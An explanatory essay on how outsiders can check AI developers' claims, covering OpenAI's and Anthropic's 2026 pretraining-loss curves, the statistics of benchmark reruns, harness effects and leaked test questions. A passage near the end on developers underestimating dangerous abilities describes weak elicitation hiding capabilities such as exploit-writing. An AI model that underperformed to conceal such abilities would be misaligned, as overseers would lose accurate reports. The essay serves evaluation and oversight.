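Reproducing a paper now involves large costs besides labour. Huxiu reports that a full reproduction cost SAI a median of about $8,900 per paper, and that 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each. *RECLAIM* kept its tasks affordable by choosing the smallest experiment that supported each paper's main claim and allowing at most 96 hours on one high-end chip. Checkers with little money can test a frontier developer's method on a similarly small scale, as the Berkeley group did with its $30 puzzle. They cannot repeat the training run, which cost about $6 million even for DeepSeek's unusually cheap base model.

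## Worked example: the pretraining loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can still analyse the measurements developers publish from their training runs. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a curve showing how well their base models predict text. OpenAI's curve bends sharply downwards in 2026. Over the next two weeks, people outside the company argued about whether the bend is real, what caused it, and whether it means that AI capabilities are improving faster.

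### What log-perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss, is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that really do come next. For a text of *n* tokens it is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token after reading everything before it. Perplexity is *e*^*L*.

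In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, 2.00, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is about 7.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

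OpenAI's values are much lower than this. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, and code is full of repeated names and fixed patterns that are easy to predict. The table converts the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
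|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The last column is the geometric mean, *e*^(−*L*). Even a modest-looking improvement, such as from 37% to 47%, compounds over a long text. If the loss is 0.23 lower per token, the exact text of a 100-token passage is *e*^23, or about ten billion, times more probable.

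### How a tokenizer changes the number

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Two models with different tokenizers predict different units, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Imagine a file of 4,000 bytes and two models that give the whole file exactly the same probability:

| | Shorter tokens | Longer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 900 |
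| Total loss over the file | 900 | 900 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The models predict the file equally well, yet the loss per token is 11% higher with the longer tokens. Dividing by bytes removes the difference, because the file has the same number of bytes however a program cuts it up. The AI developer Magic uses this unit in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which compares base models by their bits per byte on private code. (One bit is 0.693 of the units in the table.)

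OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period its chart covers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer and GPT-4o used the newer o200k, and that some readers worried the chart might not correct for the change.

### What OpenAI released and claimed

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published a chart of log-perplexity for OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, along with an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured all of them on the same text, which it had held out of training.

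OpenAI did not release the text, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement or test another developer's model on the same text. The chart also doesn't show how much computation each model took to train. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of held-out data was small.

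The post claims that losses fell much faster in 2026. It also links loss to capability by pairing points on the curve with what models could do at the time, such as fluent conversation at 0.99 and groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. It forecasts that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

OpenAI matched abilities to loss values after the fact, which makes the pairings weaker evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A rule fitted to past models may not work for the next one, so the expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 is little more than a guess. It can be tested if OpenAI keeps publishing loss values for the same text.

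### METR's two-segment fit

Two days later METR published its re-analysis. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines, joined at a break in February 2026, to the values for released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

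The general form of such a fit, with *t* for time and *c* for the date of the break, is

*L*(*t*) = *a* − *b*₁*t* before the break

*L*(*t*) = *a* − *b*₁*c* − *b*₂(*t* − *c*) after it

The usual way to fit it is to try many possible dates for the break. For each date, a program finds the starting level *a* and the slopes *b*₁ and *b*₂ that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the lines and the points. It then picks the date with the smallest sum. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, and choosing the best of many dates improves the fit further, so a good fit alone doesn't prove that a break happened.

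Few points determine the second slope. At least four of the 13 models in OpenAI's data (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before 2026, which leaves at most nine, all released within about nine months. Some of these may share a pretraining run, in which case they are not independent measurements.

Whether this is enough depends on how far individual models lie from the trend. Suppose the slope is fitted to five models evenly spread over nine months. If each typically lies 0.01 from the trend, the standard error of the slope is about 0.017 a year, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between slopes of 0.022 and 0.156. If they typically lie 0.04 away, the standard error is 0.067, and the two slopes differ by only two standard errors. Loss on a fixed text has little random error, but a developer's decision to train an unusually large or small model can easily move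 a point off the trend.

METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The headline figure depends heavily on how flat the curve was before 2026, because the speed-up is a ratio and the earlier slope is its small denominator. If that slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, the speed-up would be 4.9 times, and if it were 0.012, the speed-up would be 13 times.

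The dates also affect how fast loss appears to fall. METR plotted the models by release date, but companies do not always release a model as soon as they finish training it. If loss falls by 0.12 between two models released nine months apart, the rate appears to be 0.16 a year. But if the first model was ready three months before its release and the second was released without delay, the fall took a year and the rate is 0.12.

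METR left the internal model out of the fit, so it can serve as a rough test of the line. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this model, so the downward movement continued in data not used to fit the line. The model has no release date, so it is only weak evidence about the exact slope.

Steady growth in computation would not normally produce a steepening curve like this one. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by less than the last. For example, if the floor were 0.60 and loss fell by a fifth of the remaining distance each year, the yearly falls from GPT-3.5's 0.99 would be 0.078, 0.062, 0.050 and 0.040. For the curve to steepen, a developer has to increase computation faster than before, find better methods or data, or change something that affects the test.

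### Could the measurement have created the bend?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the last of these, that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts it but accepts that it is possible. One mechanism Ord suggested is that newer models are trained with more focus on code. If so, they would improve faster at predicting OpenAI's source code than at predicting text in general.

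In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They judged that loss on one fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better methods for a 3.7-fold gain. Changes in data can make loss on one kind of text misleading, and at this scale they improved efficiency more than changes in methods did.

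A small test set can still show the trend, because every model reads the same text. An unusually hard file raises all their losses together, so its effect mostly cancels out when a checker compares them. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent other text. In particular, if AI agents wrote much of the code, newer models may predict it well because it resembles their own output. OpenAI could test for this by publishing losses separately for older and newer files.

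The tokenizer can't explain the bend unless OpenAI changed it again in 2026, but it could have made the curve before 2026 look too flat. If o200k splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens than cl100k, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.94 instead of 0.91. METR's earlier line falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. Correcting for this would raise that fall to about 0.10 and reduce the speed-up from seven times to about five. The 3% is hypothetical, but anyone with a collection of code can measure the real difference, because OpenAI has published both tokenizers.

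### Ivanov's test on open-weight models

Outsiders can use open-weight models to study the question about code themselves. On 30 November, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reported such a test on 19 reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to one trillion parameters.

Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on nine datasets in three groups: web text, code and miscellaneous. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have seen it. The losses were also independent of the tokenizer, which removes the problem described above.

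Ivanov compared the losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The index gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and fits them so that the predicted score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

With a steepness of 0.1, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 20 points better scores 88%. Two models that share no benchmarks can be compared on this scale, as long as enough benchmarks overlap across the wider set of models. The size of a point is a convention, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale need not represent as much progress as one near the bottom.

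The test fitted a simple formula:

ECI = constant + *b* × (base model's loss) + *c* × (release date)

This explained 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models (R² = 0.90). The results hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web text, which is evidence against Ord's concern. Models that predicted one group of texts well generally predicted the others well too. But the agreement was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI's chart uses only one. Losses on code and web text could also agree across 19 models from many developers even if one developer shifted its training towards code. Ivanov's result makes Ord's explanation less likely but can't exclude it for OpenAI.

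Among models with the same loss, later releases scored higher on ECI, by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). About half of the improvement therefore came from factors that loss does not measure, mainly the training that follows pretraining.

Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the 52% applies to the leading closed models. All 19 models in the sample were already reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so the analysis misses the jump in ability when a developer first adds reasoning. Restricting the analysis to a single developer changed the result noticeably, although 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov also had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. The broader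 finding, that models with equal loss can differ widely in ability, transfers much better to closed models, and OpenAI's models are a clear example.

### The delayed-work explanation

Even if the measurement is sound, the bend may have a less dramatic cause than a general speed-up in research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary improvements its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power that it had previously lacked a working method to use.

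By gw's estimate, Spud and GPT-6.2 are five to six months apart. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw doesn't claim to have proved this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

The best evidence for gw's account may be GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses on the chart, while GPT-5.2, which came out between them, is close to GPT-4. OpenAI had therefore reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year before the steep part of the curve. It then went back to weaker base models, presumably because they were cheaper to run, and improved them in later training. So some of the fall in loss in 2026 only returns OpenAI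 to where it was with GPT-4.5.

A company that made steady progress in the laboratory but put little of it into new base models until 2026 would produce a flat loss curve followed by a steep one. To see how much this delay alone could explain, a checker can average the progress over the whole period. Log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times METR's earlier rate and well under half its later one.

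Delayed work doesn't easily explain the whole fall in loss. GPT-6.2's loss is well below GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI went beyond its old record within months of matching it. gw's argument also doesn't show how much of the accumulated research was ordinary human work and how much came from AI assistance. If the catch-up explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, that explanation will look much worse.

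### Anthropic's curve and reply

A second company's curve is a useful comparison because a delay at OpenAI shouldn't affect it. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to set common limits on development. Techkoll reports that METR, in its updated analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thought this might be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

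This is roughly what we would expect if gw is partly right. Two companies could each reduce their loss by 0.22 over four years, one by 0.02 a year for three years and then 0.16, the other by 0.05 a year and then 0.07. The first would have sped up eightfold and the second by 40%, despite making the same total progress. Anthropic's milder bend suggests that something beyond OpenAI's backlog changed in 2026, and that the change was probably much smaller than sevenfold.

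The two charts don't show which company has the better base models, because the companies measured loss on different texts. A model can have a loss of 0.8 on repetitive code and 2 on news articles without being any better at code than its rivals. Differences between tokenizers could distort the comparison further. The slopes are also hard to compare, since predictable text leaves less room for improvement. For a valid comparison, both companies would have to run their models on the same text and report loss per byte.

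Kaplan also explained that loss gives an incomplete picture of capability because it describes the base model and doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Anthropic still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

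OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. If these are ECI points, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the best models. OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o, so the gain at fixed loss was more than three times as fast as the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found for open-weight models. This is a good reason not to apply Ivanov's figure to OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged in its own post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

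### Why the capability indices don't bend in 2026

Neither ECI nor MCI, the METR index that Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update, shows a break in benchmark scores corresponding to early 2026. One might expect scores to have sped up then if base models had suddenly begun improving much faster.

The ECI trend also has breaks, but at different times from the loss curves. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores did so only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability scores therefore sped up while its loss was nearly flat, and the overall trend in capability scores did not change when its loss began to fall faster.

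On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll summarises. They suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly improves at predicting the next token. OpenAI's models have relied on better prediction and better token use in different proportions over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

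For example, suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes the whole task 37% of the time. If later training teaches the model to notice and repair half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99.5% of the time and completes the whole task 61% of the time. This makes the model much more useful without changing its log-perplexity.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they have less opportunity to benefit from working for longer. Epoch AI also suggested that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this type of test, and the result fits either explanation.

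METR's explanation is plausible but depends on convenient timing. For the capability trend to stay straight in 2026, gains from better use of output tokens would have had to slow at about the same time as gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from one to the other. But if Ord is right that part of the bend in the loss curve is an artefact, there is less of a discrepancy to explain. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

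Outsiders can test METR's account without OpenAI's help. They could give models released from 2024 to 2026 a set of new problems and allow only a short answer, without reasoning first. If the account is right, scores should follow the loss curve and rise faster in 2026. If they don't, the improvement in loss has had little effect on ability outside OpenAI's test text.

The indices depend on choices about fitting, as the loss curves do. METR's assessment inside Anthropic used AECI, Anthropic's variant of ECI, to chart both public and unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew that chart in several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest type of model available at each date. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data quite well. This doesn't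 contradict METR, which had argued against a jump with no change of slope. But the chart fits both a jump from building a larger model and a lasting increase in the pace of research, and these lead to very different forecasts.

### What an outsider may conclude

If OpenAI reported its measurements honestly, its base models improved at predicting the company's own code much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Neither the tokenizer nor ordinary scatter is likely to account for all of that acceleration. The factor of seven is much less reliable, and it doesn't measure how much AI progress in general has sped up. It describes one company's performance on one private text, relative to an unusually slow period.

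Anthropic's curve makes a modest, wider acceleration in pretraining more likely than not. Neither chart shows that models' practical abilities improved faster in 2026, and neither can show whether AI assistance caused the faster pretraining progress.

Outsiders should learn more from the next few models than from another refit of the same 13 points. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would need about three years. For that comparison to be useful, OpenAI would have to keep the test text and tokenization fixed and publish each model's training computation and completion date. Publishing losses per byte on a public text written after the models finished training would help even more, because other developers could report theirs on the same scale.

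## Rerunning a benchmark on the released model

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its loss measurements, because both the test text and the base models are private. Benchmark scores for a released model are easier to check, because anyone who can get the tasks and pay for the computation can run the same test and compare the result with the published score. Even when both runs are done honestly, the scores rarely match exactly, so the checker also has to work out how large a gap would cast doubt on the developer's score.

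### The procedure

A rerun has eight steps: fix the model snapshot, obtain the tasks, match the harness, choose the number of attempts and amount of computation, run the test, read a sample of transcripts, compute the error, and compare the scores.

The checker records the exact model name, the date and the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, to identify exactly what was tested. The API is a better choice than the chat product. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the company's tests because the system prompts and tools differ. The developer may also have tested a different version from the one it released, as critics alleged Meta did with Llama 4.

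The checker should also save a dated copy of the claim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed within about a day. On one mathematics test, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates.

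Outsiders can easily get the tasks for some benchmarks but cannot get them for others. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 graduate-level science questions, is public. But only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders also need the same version of the benchmark that was used for the published score, because benchmark owners correct and remove tasks.

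Matching the harness means copying the prompts, tools and limits. Epoch publishes its FrontierMath prompt and code. The model may run Python for up to 30 seconds per call, must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and has to stop at 1,000,000. A checker who halved these limits would be running a different test. If the developer hasn't published its harness, the checker can run the test once with the benchmark's standard harness and once with the settings the developer recommends to customers, and report both scores.

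The checker should choose the number of attempts before seeing any results. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, or 13%, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives eight problems, or 17%.

During the run, the checker keeps every log and separates wrong answers from refusals, timeouts and network errors. Four network errors in a 198-question test lower the score by two points if the harness counts them as wrong answers.

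Reading a sample of transcripts shows how the model arrived at its score. The sample should include both successes and failures. The checker looks for grading errors, tasks that stopped early, and correct answers the model reached in a way the designer didn't intend. Even if a random sample of 30 transcripts has none of these problems, up to about 10% of all transcripts could still have one.

### How much random error a score has

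The last two steps need some statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the earlier formula for success rates gives the standard error (SE), √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 85% on 198 questions, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/198) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 80% to 90%.

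The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Some tests include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. Miller calculated standard errors that account for this, using results from Anthropic's models. They were 1.9 times the simple standard error on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, and three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test.

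To compare two models tested on separate samples of questions, the checker combines their errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose one model scores 85.7% and another 84.5%, each on 198 questions. Their standard errors are 2.5 and 2.6 points, so the difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of 3.6 and tells us almost nothing. For the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the number of questions per model has to be

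*n* = 1.96² × (0.857 × 0.143 + 0.845 × 0.155)/0.012² ≈ 6,800

With about 7,000 questions for each model, a real gap of 1.2 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap smaller than the real one as often as larger. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 13,800 questions per model.

A paired comparison needs fewer questions. Both models answer the same ones, and the checker analyses the difference on each question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference, so their difficulty no longer adds noise. With a correlation *r* between the two models' results, the standard error becomes

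√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

If *r* is 0.5, the number of questions needed falls from 6,800 to about 3,400. Developers rarely publish results for individual questions, so an outsider usually has to run both models to make a paired comparison.

Having the model answer each question several times also helps, because it averages out luck in the answers, though not luck in which questions the test contains. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the score's variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds. In another, which compares two models on 198 questions, ten answers per question reduce the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

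A checker who reruns a benchmark tests the same model on the same 198 questions as the developer. An unusually hard selection of questions therefore lowers both scores equally, and only randomness in the model's answers can make them differ. Suppose this randomness accounts for half the variance of a single run at 84.5%. It then gives one run a standard error of 1.8 points. If both sides average ten runs, a gap of 1.6 points is statistically significant. If the developer ran the test only once and the checker ran it ten times, the gap has to be about 3.7 points. Developers could make their scores much easier to check by averaging more runs and stating how many they used.

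### Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own reruns for eight developers, using the best model it had tested from each. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a *z* value. The *p* value is the probability of a gap at least that large if it were due to chance alone, and Epoch treated *p* values below 0.05 as significant.

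| Model | Reported (%) | Epoch (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
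| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is significant. Epoch concluded that most reported scores closely match its own and that systematic overestimation seems to be rare.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that these tests would probably have caught a developer that added ten points to its score but not one that added two. A gap had to reach 1.96 standard errors to count, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and R1.

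Epoch also ignored the random error in the developers' own scores. Including it would raise the thresholds to between 5.5 and 8.9 points if the developers' errors were as large as Epoch's and independent of them, but they are not independent, because everyone used the same questions. The *z* values suggest that this matters. If Epoch's standard errors described the random gap between two runs correctly, about a third of the eight *z* values should be beyond 1 in either direction, and none is. The real random error is probably smaller than Epoch assumed, so a better test could have detected smaller gaps.

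The direction of the gaps deserves more attention than their statistical significance. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. This count excludes Mistral, which had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. If reported scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

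That is only a hint of a bias, and a bias could arise without dishonesty. With a random error of 1.8 points, a developer that ran the test twice and reported the better result would overstate its score by about one point on average. Developers may also know better than Epoch how to prompt their own models. Epoch also considered whether developers had asked each question many times and submitted the most common answer, but found no evidence of this.

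GPQA is also easy to rerun because its questions are short and multiple-choice and need only a simple harness. On tests where a model works for hours with tools, scores measured in good faith can differ by far more than a few points.

### Why honest reruns differ

The clearest recent measurements of harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to discover the rules by playing. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated a surprisingly low score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Staff read some of its attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning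 and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises earlier messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores under both arrangements. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's way of preserving reasoning and managing long conversations.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
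|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored far higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting in the standard harness. Both sets of scores are useful, because the standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to how customers use the model. ARC Prize now reports both.

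Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The same table gives Claude Opus 5 30.2%, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own software. Strands presumably used the public games, so its score isn't fully comparable, but the harness could explain most of the apparent gap between Astra and Opus 5.

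A poor harness can also hide an ability that the developer would prefer the model not to have. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected cases in which developers seemed to have underestimated their own models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objected that the company didn't explain why.

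That collection includes two other gaps just as large. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by allowing several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, but they show that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When a developer claims that a model lacks such an ability, a rerun with a better harness is more informative than an exact copy of the original test.

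Developers can also raise a score by testing several settings and reporting the best result. OpenAI's launch table gives the highest score from any effort setting. If a model were equally good at six settings and each score had a random error of 1.8 points, the highest of the six would be about 2.3 points too high on average. A checker who runs only one setting will probably get a slightly lower score.

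Limits on time or length have similar effects. According to a footnote in the post, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of hacking skill, a low score that OpenAI attributes to a limit of 300 turns. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Tools also affect scores, because a model that can run code or search the web can check its own answers.

A model's score depends partly on how its answers are graded. For HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI evaluated Anthropic's models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5. Counting those refusals as failures would lower the score, and leaving them out might raise it. Metrics with the same name may also not be comparable. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models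 independently, reports 51%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other.

Sometimes a checker can't tell which of these differences explains a gap in scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why its FrontierMath results for o3 were lower than OpenAI's: a stronger internal harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. If the scores differ, the checker should change one setting at a time, starting with the one most likely to matter, before suggesting that the developer misreported anything.

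### Leaked questions

If the rerun matches the published score, the developer probably reported that score honestly. But the score may still overstate the model's ability. A model trained on the benchmark's questions will do just as well in the rerun as in the developer's test.

One way to look for a leak is to compare a model's scores on questions the developer had with its scores on questions it didn't have. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the original version, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest group. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems that Epoch had not held out and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that were not held out and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither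 difference significant.

This makes a large leak less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so only a gap of roughly 15 points or more would be statistically significant. The Tier 4 result shows how much scores can vary in such small groups, since access to the solutions shouldn't make a model worse.

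Another check is to write new tasks after the model has finished training. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those flaws before. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on it.

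OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and they may be harder than the old ones in other ways, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure leakage. But 39% is the better guide to how Astra would do against recent flaws in a well-defended browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5% on the new test (11.5% with looser limits).

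Models can also find answers during the test. Epoch reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the original mathematics the problem was meant to require. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. FrontierMath allows models to look up papers, so the solution was legitimate.

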